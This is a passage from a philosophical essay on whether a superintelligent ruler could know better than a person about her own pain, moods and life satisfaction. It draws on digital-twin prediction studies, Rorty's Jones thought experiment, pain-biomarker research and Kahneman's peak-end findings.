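The kind of question seems to matter more. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German panel survey that asks each participant hundreds of questions on subjects such as work, family and use of time. On 183 held-back questions, their best twins reached a correlation of 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues had found. The two studies differ in several ways, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. But answers about someone's daily life probably help a lot in predicting their other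 answers about it, whereas a personality test is little help in predicting how they will respond to a puzzle about probabilities. The resident's objections concern her home, her body and her work, so a ruler with good records of these would be in a position more like that of the German study.

Averages can also hide larger errors about unusual people, which matters especially for objectors. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as 125 Facebook users, based on the users' posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Di Cursi and colleagues tested only old models, so the size of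 these errors is weak evidence of what is possible now. Still, one would expect the same pattern from any predictor that falls back on typical answers when it is unsure. If most of the town is content on higher ground, such a predictor will be least accurate about the few who aren't.

### Noise and hidden knowledge

Some of what predictors miss is noise rather than something people know about themselves. People misread questions, click the wrong box, or make up an opinion because someone asked for one.

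The formula for information shows why noise doesn't help the resident's case. Noise can make her report harder to predict, which raises H(*R*|*X*), but it then raises H(*R*|*S*,*X*) by at least as much, so the report never carries more information than before and usually carries less. If she answered every question by tossing a coin, nobody could predict her answers or learn anything from them. In the 30% example, the ruler's uncertainty about what she will say is about 0.92 bits. Roughly half of this comes from her getting it wrong one time in ten, and the rest is information about whether the move is harming her.

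Separating noise from stable differences between people requires asking them the same questions twice. Ahn and colleagues could do this because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered a set of questions a second time, about four weeks after the first. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, which left only what was particular to the person. Of the remaining variation, 61.2% was stable across the two occasions and 38.8% was noise. The twins accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation, so most of the variation they didn't predict was stable.

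Very little of the stable part came from general tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything. Most of it was specific to a person and a question together, as when someone who is generally easy to please hates stairs. The twins, which predicted each answer from hundreds of the person's other answers, captured about a tenth of this specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%, nearly six times as much. On this evidence, people's reports still contain a great deal of information that such predictors lack.

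These studies support only limited conclusions about self-knowledge because they compare answers with other answers, never with the states the answers describe. Kate would probably be just as wrong four weeks later about whether she trusts her mother, and her answer would count as stable. The studies show that H(*R*|*X*) is well above zero, so reports could be informative, but they don't show how much of it is true information about people's minds.

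A retest can also lead to the opposite error, in which a real change is counted as noise. If the resident's back hurts today but not in four weeks, her two answers will differ and both will be true. This hardly matters for opinions about public policy, which seldom change in a month, but a backache comes and goes, and those changes may be exactly what the ruler needs to hear about.

For the same reason, test-retest consistency limits only predictors that rely on what stays the same about a person. A ruler that knew how the resident had slept and how long she had been standing that morning might predict today's answer much better than her own answer from last month does.

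The existing twins also seem to leave some of the information in their data unused. Ahn and colleagues fitted a fairly simple statistical model to the same personal records and to other participants' answers to the question. It accounted for about 15% of the variation particular to each person, roughly three times as much as the twins did. Park and colleagues raised their accuracy on the opinion survey from 72.8% to 75.2% by training a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers.

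More data and more training don't always help. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the twins built from interviews fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so another two hours of the same kind of conversation might not add much. Ahn and colleagues compared two models before and after training on human answers, and both got worse at capturing what was specific to each person. But these findings are about particular methods. No method can extract information that *X* doesn't contain, but a ruler can add to *X*, and interviews and questionnaires are a tiny part of what one could record about a person's life. These studies give no evidence of a fixed amount of unpredictability that a superintelligence couldn't remove.

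Such a ruler might predict even the noise. It could know that the resident will tick "no pain" on Friday's form by mistake because she will be filling it in on a crowded bus. It would then be right to ignore a report it had predicted perfectly. But to know that this tick is a slip and that last week's wasn't, the ruler must know something about how her answers relate to how she feels, and being able to predict all her answers wouldn't be enough to tell it that.

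## Pain: can an instrument overrule the sufferer?

An instrument might show that a disc in the resident's spine is out of place, or that the floor has nothing to do with her pain. It is much less clear whether an instrument could show that her back doesn't hurt when she sincerely says it does, or whether anyone could know how she feels well enough to correct her.

### Nothing behind the feeling

The American philosopher Saul Kripke compared pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, and people usually notice it through a certain sensation, but either can occur without the other. Someone who comes in from the snow may find lukewarm water scalding, and someone with numb fingers may not notice that a cup is hot. So it makes sense to ask whether something that feels hot really is hot. Kripke thought the same question makes no sense for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain, and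 nothing else is. A thermometer can show that a bather is wrong about the water's temperature but not about how the water feels to him, whereas a pain detector would have to show that people are wrong about the feeling itself.

Acquaintance theory, which philosophers usually associate with Bertrand Russell, offers an account of how people know that they are in pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory says that this awareness is direct in two ways. People don't infer a headache from something else, and no event or process comes between the headache and their awareness of it. Someone who infers from a wet pavement that it rained overnight may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it. With a headache, there seems to be no step at which such a mistake could occur. A brain reader has many such steps, from the sensors to the model that interprets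 their signals. Better engineering could make each step more reliable, but a ruler using the device would still be inferring the sufferer's pain from something else.

The psychologist and philosopher William James objected in 1884 that direct contact with a sensation isn't yet knowledge of it. To know that she is in pain, the resident also has to classify what she feels as pain, rather than as cold or pressure. One reply is that she can attend to the feeling and think "I'm having *this*", where her attention fixes what "this" means. She could hardly be wrong about that, but the ruler wouldn't learn much from it. Another reply, which goes back to Russell, is that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge that involves no classifying. Neither reply rules out error in the sentence "My back hurts", which uses a word she had to learn from other people. Most acquaintance theorists accept that people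 can have false beliefs about their experiences, and claim certainty only for beliefs that people form by attending closely to what they feel.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson attacked even the modest idea that anyone in pain is in a position to know it. His example was a person who feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up, but the argument also applies to a fading backache. Suppose the ache fades so gradually that the sufferer can't tell how she feels now from how she will feel a second later. Williamson held that she knows she is in pain only if she couldn't easily have been wrong, which here means that she must still be in pain a second later. If being in pain always put her in a position to know it, every painful second would be followed by another, and the ache would never end. Since it does end, there must be moments when she is in pain and can't know it. Some philosophers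 answer that intense sensations, at least, may always be knowable. That is plausible for a burn, but it doesn't cover the faint aches that people notice only when a doctor asks.

The case for the sufferer's authority is strongest when the pain is intense, present and has her full attention. That authority doesn't extend to what causes the pain, and remembered pain raises separate difficulties.

### Baier's liar and Rorty's Jones

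The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. One objection is that people seem to have the last word on their own sensations, but nobody has the last word on a brain process. Smart's answer, quoted in Rorty's *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), is that until there is a good theory of the brain, Smith's reports are the only guide to what Smith experiences, so people have adopted a rule of language that normally "what Smith says goes". This suggests that the rule could lapse once there was a better guide.

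Kurt Baier replied in 1962 that Smart had confused a shortage of outside evidence about pain with the privacy of pain itself. If brain readings always matched what truthful people say about their pain, and a reading then contradicted Smith, others might conclude that he was lying. But Baier thought they could never conclude that he was mistaken, because it makes no sense to be mistaken about whether one has a pain. On this view, physiology can give other people evidence that Smith is in pain, but it can't determine what counts as his being in pain.

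Baier's position already gives the ruler considerable power. The ruler could say that the resident is lying about her back pain, but not that she is mistaken about it.

In reply, Smart admitted that while he felt pain, no gadget on his skull could make him take back the statement that he was in pain. If the gadget found nothing in common between his brain processes at those times, he would have to give up his theory and might accept that the mind isn't physical. Rorty thought this concession dealt with an uninteresting case, in which the brain theory fails. He was more interested in what happens when the theory has worked for everyone for a very long time and then one person disagrees with it.

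Rorty's story takes place in a future where scientists have found the same brain process behind pain in every subject, and where doctors relieve pain only by acting directly on the brain. A man called Jones is wearing an encephalograph, which records his brain activity, when something burns him for the first time. The device shows the process that goes with pain. Jones also behaves like someone in pain, yet he thinks he feels none. He is reading the device himself and is sincerely puzzled, so he isn't lying. When something freezes, pricks or hits him, he says it hurts, like anyone else.

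According to Rorty, Jones would first suspect that he wasn't using the word "pain" as other people do. If someone told him that it also covers what people feel when they burn themselves, he might answer that he does feel something then, but that it is nothing like what he feels when something hits him. He may be misusing the word, or he may be misidentifying the feeling. With most things, one can find out which it is. If a child calls a fox a dog, her parents can show her clear pictures of both and see whether she has mixed up the words or just didn't get a good look. Nobody can do that with Jones's feeling. Rorty compares him to a man who uses "blue" in all the usual ways but won't accept that blue is a colour, because it is so different from red and yellow.

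People could settle whether Jones understands the word "pain" by adopting a convention that anyone who shows pain behaviour after a burn, but sincerely denies being in pain, doesn't understand it. But the denial would prove this only if Jones really had the sensation that others call pain, so the convention would be a public test for being in pain, and it would override what he said. Rorty's dilemma is that if there is such a test, others can overrule a sincere report by saying that the speaker has misused the word, even if nobody ever misjudges a pain. If there isn't, they can't rule out that Jones doesn't know what pain is, which is far more likely than that one of their best theories is false. Rorty concludes that calling Jones infallible is an "empty compliment", because he can't be wrong as long as he knows what the word means, but other people decide whether he does.

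Rorty then describes how such a test might come about. To speed up language learning, parents give their children portable encephalographs that murmur "pain" in their ears whenever the appropriate brain process occurs. At first, this is the process that has always accompanied sincere reports of pain by people who learned the word in the old way. Eventually, it is whatever process the makers have set the machine to respond to, much as a metre became whatever matched the standard metre. Others could then tell a speaker that her brain isn't in the state she learned to call pain and that her training must have failed, without accusing her of lying.

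Baier could object that these people would no longer be talking about pain. Rorty doesn't think he has to grant this. He asks whether there would then be some private subject that everyone had once discussed and since lost touch with. In at least some cases, there seems to be one. Suppose a faulty machine gives no signal whenever a child has toothache. She learns not to call toothache pain, and by her society's standard she speaks correctly, but she still wants it to stop. If the ruler treats only what people have learned to call pain, it will leave her toothache untreated.

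### A status that people could withdraw

In *Incorrigibility as the mark of the mental* (2014, first published in 1970), Rorty argued that the mental is distinctive because reports about it are incorrigible, meaning that there is no accepted procedure for overruling them. Tortoreto explains in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (2024) that for Rorty this applies strictly to thoughts and sensations. Reports of beliefs, desires and intentions are only nearly incorrigible, because a person's later actions can count against them.

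Sikora (1974), in *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory*, stresses that on Rorty's account sincere reports are "currently treated as incorrigible". In his reply, *More On Incorrigibility* (1974), Rorty compares being mental to being a capital crime. A legislature can abolish capital crimes without preventing any murders. Similarly, people could stop giving the sufferer the last word, and a burn would presumably feel the same as before.

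Tortoreto thinks incorrigibility can survive even when access to a sensation is no longer exclusive. The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and share a bridge of brain tissue, report being directly aware of each other's sensations. Tortoreto argues that there would be no procedure for correcting either twin, because the other has the same experience. This argument works as long as the twins agree. If one reported a pain and the other, paying just as much attention, felt nothing, they would have the same problem as Jones and his encephalograph. A ruler wired into the resident's nerves so that it felt her backache too would be in the second twin's position, and the wiring wouldn't settle whom to believe when they disagreed.

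Rorty was probably right that the practice could end, but his definition doesn't distinguish good reasons for ending it from bad ones. People might accept a procedure because it works, or because they are afraid to refuse it. A ruler could make its pain detector the accepted test by decree, and the resident's reports would then no longer be incorrigible, even if the detector was useless.

### What Jones's critics can save

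Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, defends the claim that anyone who believes she is in pain must be in pain. Jackson calls this incorrigibility, but, as Tortoreto points out, it is really infallibility. Jackson goes through the arguments against the claim and concludes that none works, but doesn't try to prove the claim itself.

Some of these arguments rely on cases like the spy who expects a hot iron and gets an ice cube. Jackson discusses an initiation trick with a red-hot poker and a piece of ice, and suggests that the victim believes only that a hot poker is touching him and that hot pokers cause burning pain. These beliefs imply that he is in pain, but people don't believe everything their beliefs imply. This is possible, though the victim would have to be oddly slow to draw the obvious conclusion.

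Another argument is that if brain science could identify both pain and the belief that one is in pain, a scanner might one day show the belief without the pain. Jackson replies that this would only be strong evidence that the person is mistaken about being in pain, and that one can have strong evidence for something impossible. For example, a brilliant and very cautious mathematician who has never been wrong about what is a theorem might announce that one statement is a theorem and that another is not, although the second follows from the first. The mathematician's record is strong evidence for both announcements, but they can't both be true.

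Jackson also considers the objection that if reports of pain were infallible, one honest person could refute any law about pain and the brain. The reply is that something could refute any scientific law, and honest testimony may as well be one of the things that can. Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that honest testimony against a well-confirmed law is very unlikely.

Jackson distinguishes believing that one is in pain from believing that the word "pain" applies to what one feels. A Frenchman who knows no English can believe he is in pain without any belief about the English word. Similarly, Jones could be wrong about the word but right about his feeling, so Rorty's argument doesn't show that anyone has misjudged a pain. But other people have no direct access to Jones's beliefs and must decide how to respond to what he says. Even if Jackson is right about infallibility, a society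 could still overrule every report of pain that its instruments contradicted.

In *Rorty's Critique of the Privacy Objection to the Identity Theory*, Fowler disputes Rorty's claim that nobody can tell misnaming from misjudging. We can check whether a speaker calls it pain when he sees someone else burn himself, whether he is generally honest, and whether he has any reason to joke. These tests aren't perfect, but neither is a bathroom scale, and people still use one to weigh themselves. Fowler describes a girl who says that her headache is too bad for school. Her mother can check whether she is trying to avoid something there, whether she winces, and whether she turns down her favourite food. If the girl passes all these tests for weeks and even the most thorough medical examination finds nothing, Fowler thinks that a conscientious person would be perplexed but would accept that she was probably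 sincere.

Fowler also doubts that Jones would begin by questioning his own English. Jones seems more likely to think that the experts didn't know what they were talking about, that someone was playing a joke on him, or that he had gone mad.

If Jones passes tests like these, Rorty's favourite explanation becomes much less likely, because Jones seems to know what "pain" means and to mean what he says. Then either he is misjudging his own feeling or the encephalograph is wrong about him. Fowler's tests don't help to choose between these possibilities, because they test the speaker's honesty and vocabulary. Baier would say that only the second makes sense, but someone who doesn't already agree with Baier will want to know how often each kind of mistake happens.

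### One Jones and a thousand

Rorty says that the theory has little to fear from Jones but a great deal to fear from a large accumulation of people like him. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a detector is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, that sincere reports are wrong in 1 case in 100, and that the errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the detector and the reports will disagree about 11 times, and the detector will be right in about 10 of them. A ruler that always sided with the detector would then do well. But if sincere reports are never wrong, every disagreement is the detector's error, even if it errs only once in a million cases. So an excellent record isn't enough to justify siding with the detector, which must also be wrong less often than the people it contradicts.

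We can't conclude much from a single disagreement, which might be due to a loose sensor or something unusual about Jones's nerves or upbringing. But if a thousand people who had never met all passed Fowler's tests and all said that a burn didn't hurt although the detector showed pain, it would be a strange coincidence if they had all made the same mistake about an ordinary word. A more natural conclusion would be that the detector was picking up something that usually accompanies pain but didn't in these people. Scientists would then look for what makes these people's brains different, and they would need to trust the thousand denials to find it.

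The resident is only one person, so this difference works against her. If nobody else on the new estate complains of a bad back, the ruler has some reason to treat her as a Jones. But if the ruler dismisses each conflicting report as a personal oddity and keeps no record, it could meet a thousand such people and never notice the evidence accumulating against its theory.

### Where a detector gets its authority

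To identify which brain process is the pain process, researchers first need people to say when they are in pain. People normally test an instrument by checking it against something they already trust. For sensations, that is introspection, so researchers have to use introspection to find out how reliable introspection is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this general difficulty "the problem of calibration". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks researchers can only check whether the results of introspection are consistent with each other and with other evidence. There is no consensus on how to weigh that evidence.

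In the invented example, the detector and the reports disagreed in about 11 cases out of 1,000. They would disagree just as often if the error rates were swapped, so that the detector was wrong in 1 case in 100 and the reports in 1 case in 1,000. Comparing the two with each other therefore can't show which is wrong more often.

But a detector could still be more accurate than the reports it was trained on, because training on thousands of reports may average out their errors. With enough cases, researchers could use a third kind of evidence to find out which is more accurate, without assuming in advance that either is right. Suppose observers judge whether people are in pain from their movements, such as the way they protect a sore limb. Suppose also that these judgments are wrong in 1 case in 10, and that their errors are independent of those in the detector and the reports. If the detector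 is more accurate than the reports, it will disagree with the observers in about 101 cases out of 1,000, and the reports will disagree with them in about 108. If the reports are more accurate, these figures will be reversed.

This depends on the errors being independent, which is hard to establish for pain. Jones's movements and his encephalograph reading both indicate that he is in pain, but the same brain process may cause both, in which case they aren't independent evidence. Perhaps that process detects danger to the body and makes people pull away from a flame, and in everyone but Jones it also hurts. Only the reports of people like Jones could show that this process and pain are different things.

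Thermometers are only a partial precedent for a ruler who wants an instrument to overrule sufferers. People could tell hot from cold by touch long before thermometers existed, and nobody would have believed the first ones if they had shown boiling water as colder than snow. People now trust the thermometer over the hand because heat turned out to be something in the water, which physicists could study in many ways that didn't depend on anyone's skin. If Kripke is right, nothing is related to pain in the way that the motion of molecules is related to the feeling of warmth. A detector might measure the causes of pain as a thermometer measures heat, but we would still have to rely on sufferers to learn which of those causes hurt.

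So the ruler could reasonably trust an instrument over a single report, especially if there was also evidence of how the report had gone wrong. If the resident ticked "no pain" on a crowded bus while the detector showed a bad backache, the ruler could fairly assume she had made a mistake. Usually it could also just ask her again, and she would correct the form. Overruling her is much harder to justify if she has read the question carefully, attended to her back, and still says it doesn't hurt.

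A pain detector could not overrule people's reports in general. If most of the people it identified as being in pain calmly denied it, there would no longer be any reason to think that it detected pain. At most it could correct a certain kind of report, such as the numbers patients give on a scale from 0 to 10. Two patients in equal pain may give different numbers, and a detector might show that stoical patients tend to pick low ones. But it could do this only because it had been calibrated against other patients' numbers.

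### Forty-three per cent of a gap

A 2021 study of knee pain in the United States shows how a model can learn from patients' reports something that experts had missed. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears down the joint, report much more pain than white patients. Their X-rays look somewhat worse on average, but radiologists' grades account for little of the difference in pain. The extra pain might have come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or from something in the knee that the grading system overlooked. Doctors had developed that system decades earlier in white British populations.

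The researchers used data on 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The data included 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one time. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray alone how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on the other 1,295 patients.

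In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43%. The network also explained more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and by education (30% against 8%) than the grades did.

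The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, so its advantage can't have come only from recognising Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for them. But when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size.

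This is good evidence for listening to sufferers. The patients' complaints contained information about their knees that trained experts didn't get from the same X-rays. That could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get surgery. In the study's data, Black patients had lower odds of knee surgery than others and about twice the odds of taking opioids. If doctors used the network's measure of severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%, though the study didn't test whether those operations would help.

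The same results also give the ruler some support. Once the network had been trained on thousands of other people's reports, it could detect signs of pain in a new patient's X-ray without a report from her. So information that only patients had at first can later become available to someone who doesn't consult the patient. A ruler with more images and many other kinds of records would presumably recover more of it.

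But the network was far better at explaining the gap between groups than at predicting how much any particular person hurt. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores (R² = 0.16), compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The other 84% may reflect things that an X-ray can't show, causes outside the knee, and differences in how people use the scale. If a patient said that her knee was fine and the network predicted severe pain, a doctor would be foolish to believe the network. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still account for part of it. Either way, the patients were in pain. The grades were at most a poor guide to the cause, and the researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network had used.

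### Reading pain from the brain

Brain activity might be a better measure of pain than an X-ray, which shows only a possible cause. The best-known brain measure is the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of activity in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. According to the review *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain*, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, and from expecting or recalling pain, with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%. It also weakened when people received an opioid.

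Using a test with 94% accuracy to challenge what people say about their pain would lead to many mistakes in an ordinary population. If 100 of 1,000 residents were in pain, a test with exactly 94% sensitivity and specificity would detect 94 of them but also flag 54 of the 900 who weren't. More than a third of those flagged would be free of pain. Telling a hot stimulus from a warm one in a laboratory is also probably easier than detecting a dull backache in someone who has slept badly and is worried about her workshop.

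Research since then has made progress, mostly on differences between people. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined six fMRI datasets with 1,046 participants in total. People's brain responses to laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pain correlated with how sensitive they were to pain. *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (Zhang, Geng and Hu, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 633 people. How much a person's brain activity varied over time was related to how well they could tell weaker pains from stronger ones.

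A more recent EEG study, *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about comparisons between people. Tiemann and colleagues looked for what in the brain explains why the same stimulus sometimes hurts more and sometimes less. They gave brief painful stimuli to 161 healthy participants, retested them four weeks later, and repeated the experiment with 111 new people. The patterns behind changes within one person held up, but those behind differences between people didn't. The three studies measured different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But if this one is right, a ruler using EEG would be better at telling whether the resident's back hurts more today than yesterday than whether it hurts more than her neighbour's. It would also need her earlier ratings to learn what her pain looks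 like, so its check on her reports would still depend on what she had told it before.

Other recent work also depends on reports. *Predicting pain location from resting-state brain fMRI* tested its method on four patients with severe chronic pain. The patients marked where they hurt on digital body maps several times a day during a ten-day hospital stay, and the researchers judged their predictions against such maps. In *Predicting Pain*, Han, Valentini and Halder (2026) trained models to tell lasting heat pain from harmless warmth and rest in 36 people, but they still describe finding reliable neural signatures of pain as a critical challenge. None of this work is close to Rorty's encephalograph, although it is little guide to what a superintelligent ruler could build.

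Doctors have practical reasons to want such an instrument. In *Innovations in acute and chronic pain biomarkers*, Mackey, Aghaeepour and colleagues (2025) reviewed biomarkers, or measurable signs of what is happening in the body. These include brain scans, blood tests, software that analyzes faces for signs of pain, and sensors that track movement. The researchers call subjective reports the gold standard, but note that rating scales are only moderately reliable and that context influences them. Biomarkers matter most where there is no report to overrule, as with infants and unconscious patients. A detector trained on people who can speak might be very valuable for those who can't, but it would be hard to check whether it worked as well on them.

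Medicine's rule for everyone else has become less absolute. Djordjevic and Saab (2024), in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, reject Margo McCaffery's influential definition of pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is" because they think it makes pain so private that nobody could share or treat it. They point out that a psychiatrist can correct a patient's honest belief that she is depressed. But they are just as critical of plans to replace the patient's report with a pain meter, and propose treating the report as the ground truth and adding physiological measurements to it. They don't fully explain what a doctor should do when a good measurement contradicts that report, which is the situation Jones was in.

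The International Association for the Study of Pain, the field's leading professional body, revised its definition of pain in 2020. *Don't tell me, show me* gives the new definition, which describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. A person whose body shows no damage can therefore be in pain. According to the notes to the definition, nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. This rules out inferring the resident's backache from the nerves in her back alone, though it doesn't directly address a scan of her whole brain.

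The association adds in its notes that people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences. Rorty's argument about Jones relies on roughly this point, since people can learn a concept badly. Even so, the association says that others should respect a person's report of an experience as pain, though it doesn't say that such reports are always true. A doctor can follow this rule without siding with Baier or Rorty. The ruler could do the same by treating the resident's back as painful even when the ruler's instruments show nothing wrong.

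## Satisfaction: present, remembered and forecast

The ruler could believe everything the resident says about her back and still misjudge how much the pain matters to her. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, points out that how much people mind a pain depends on their hopes, values and expectations as well as on how it feels. Someone who hurt her back building her own house may hardly mind an ache that she would find intolerable in a house somebody else chose for her.

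When the resident says she isn't content in the new rooms, she could mean that she feels low this morning, that she has mostly felt low since the move, that her life is going badly by her own standards, or that she will never be happy there. Strictly, only the claim about her standards denies that she is satisfied, because satisfaction is a judgement and not a feeling. But people easily confuse these claims, and the ruler's chance of knowing better than she does is much higher for some than for others.

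### Moods that people don't notice

Many psychologists have treated what people say about their own happiness as final. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes one of them, Michael Argyle: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disagreed, but only because he thought people remember their feelings badly.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron (2007) goes further in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?*, arguing that people can be badly wrong even about how they feel at the moment. Most of these errors are about moods. A stabbing pain is sudden and localized, but mild anxiety may affect everything a person does for months without her noticing it. She may realize how tense she was only when a week by the sea relaxes her, much as people notice the hum of a refrigerator when it stops.

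She may have felt tense before she thought about it, although one could reply that the tension began only then, in which case she made no mistake about her feelings. People do seem to have experiences without noticing that they are having them. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they had been daydreaming since the top. They were aware of the daydream all along, but didn't notice that they were daydreaming. The same can presumably happen with a mood.

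Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect on it carefully. This is more controversial than the claim Haybron needs, which is only that moods are easy to miss. If Schwitzgebel's claim were true in general, it would also cast doubt on what people say about intense pain.

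Haybron also has a broader idea of happiness than most people do. He thinks it involves more than conscious emotions, according to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On such a view, a woman who feels fine all day but would burst into tears if she dropped a cup isn't very happy. She may not know how close to tears she is, but a ruler that had seen how she reacted when she dropped cups before might know.

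The resident has less authority about her present mood than about a present pain. The ruler might notice from her sleep and her short temper that she has been anxious for weeks, although she says she is fine. In most cases, though, the ruler could just tell her what it had seen, and she might well recognise the mood once she looked for it.

### Choosing the longer trial

Remembering a feeling requires a person to recall what happened and then combine many moments into one verdict. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment designed to show how wrong that verdict can be. Thirty-two male students each put one hand into painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more seconds while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C,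 which most of them still found unpleasant. Seven minutes after the second trial, the students chose which of the two to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus another half-minute of milder pain. During both trials, the students had used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 over the final half-minute of the longer one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

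Their preferred explanation is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. An earlier study of patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, fits this. Patients rated their discomfort every minute. Their later judgements depended on the worst and final minutes, while the length of the procedure, which varied from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference. The doctors and nurses who were present made the same mistake when they judged how much the patients had suffered.

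The students seem to have misjudged the past rather than knowingly accepted more discomfort for a better ending. Such a choice could be reasonable, since people prefer stories that end well and may feel the same way about cold water. But most of the students also said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which contradicted their own dial readings. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone who had just endured the first 60 seconds would have turned down a towel to keep a hand in the water.

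A ruler with a record of how the resident felt from hour to hour could therefore correct her memory of the old house. She may remember one lovely evening by the river and the sad day she left, but have forgotten many damp mornings. But the students' dial readings were also first-person reports, and Kahneman and colleagues could show that the students were wrong afterwards only by trusting those readings.

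The experiment also shows that a ruler can increase people's pain by giving them what it correctly predicts they would choose. Anyone who knew about the effect of endings could have predicted that most students would choose the longer trial, which involved more pain than the shorter one.

### Finding out and deciding

Surveys usually measure satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers may not match their moods. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) quotes two examples from Haybron. A gloomy philosopher may be satisfied with her life because she thinks her work is worthwhile, and people in a pleasant small town may be cheerful most of the time yet dissatisfied because they long for the city.

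The philosopher Wayne Sumner made such judgements central to *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argued that a person's life goes well for her when she endorses it as she experiences it, provided she is informed and autonomous. Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008) quotes Sumner as saying that someone who sees her circumstances clearly is "sovereign over her well-being".

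Sumner requires satisfaction to be informed because of cases like that of a businessman who dies satisfied with his life, believing that his family loves him and his neighbours respect him. In fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children are nice to him only so that they can borrow the car, and his business partner is stealing from him. If he had learned the truth, he might have decided that his life had been a farce, or that it had been wonderful anyway. Sumner thinks there is no correct answer for him to discover, because it is up to him how much the deception matters.

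The autonomy requirement deals with people who expect very little because someone has taught them to, or because hardship has worn them down. Sumner wouldn't take a destitute beggar's contentment at face value if the beggar had never had a chance to form other standards.

This would allow the ruler to challenge the resident's judgement in two ways. It could show her that she is wrong about her situation, for example by pointing out that most of her old neighbours live a ten-minute walk away. Or it could show that someone had manipulated her standards, though that charge could also apply to the ruler if it had influenced them itself. But it couldn't correct her for caring more about those neighbours than about dry floors.

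When she judges her life, she is partly finding things out. She may already know what she wants from a home and only need to check whether the new one provides it. She can get this wrong, and a well-informed ruler may get it right. But she may never have asked herself how many dry winters would make up for losing the sound of the river. If so, the ruler has no answer to discover in her mind. She has to decide how much each counts, and her decision helps to settle whether she is satisfied.

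Plant objects to giving such decisions too much power over how well a life goes. Suppose a man decides on Monday that nothing matters except having studied some philosophy, which he has, and on Tuesday that nothing matters except being King of England, which he isn't. If his judgement determines how well his life goes, he had the best possible life on Monday and the worst possible one on Tuesday, although only his opinion changed. Requiring him to have the facts doesn't avoid this result, because he was right about the facts on both days. Plant compares this with height. A person should believe he is tall because he is tall, and believing it doesn't make him taller.

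This is a serious problem for the claim that a person's judgement settles her welfare, but less of one for the claim that it settles whether she is satisfied. The would-be king may have a good life, but on Tuesday he isn't satisfied with it. Likewise, the ruler might be right that the resident is better off on higher ground, but that is a different claim from saying that she is satisfied there.

Petersen raises two other difficulties for Sumner. First, an informed person may judge the same stretch of her life differently at different times, and it isn't clear which judgement should count. Second, suppose a stranger threatens to shoot a man with what turns out to be a toy gun. The man's terror depends on a false belief, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that he wasn't badly off during the threat, which is hard to accept. If the resident were miserable because of a false rumour that the ruler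 was about to demolish her workshop, the ruler could correct the rumour, but it would be absurd to conclude that her misery hadn't counted.

### Sunny days and questions about dating

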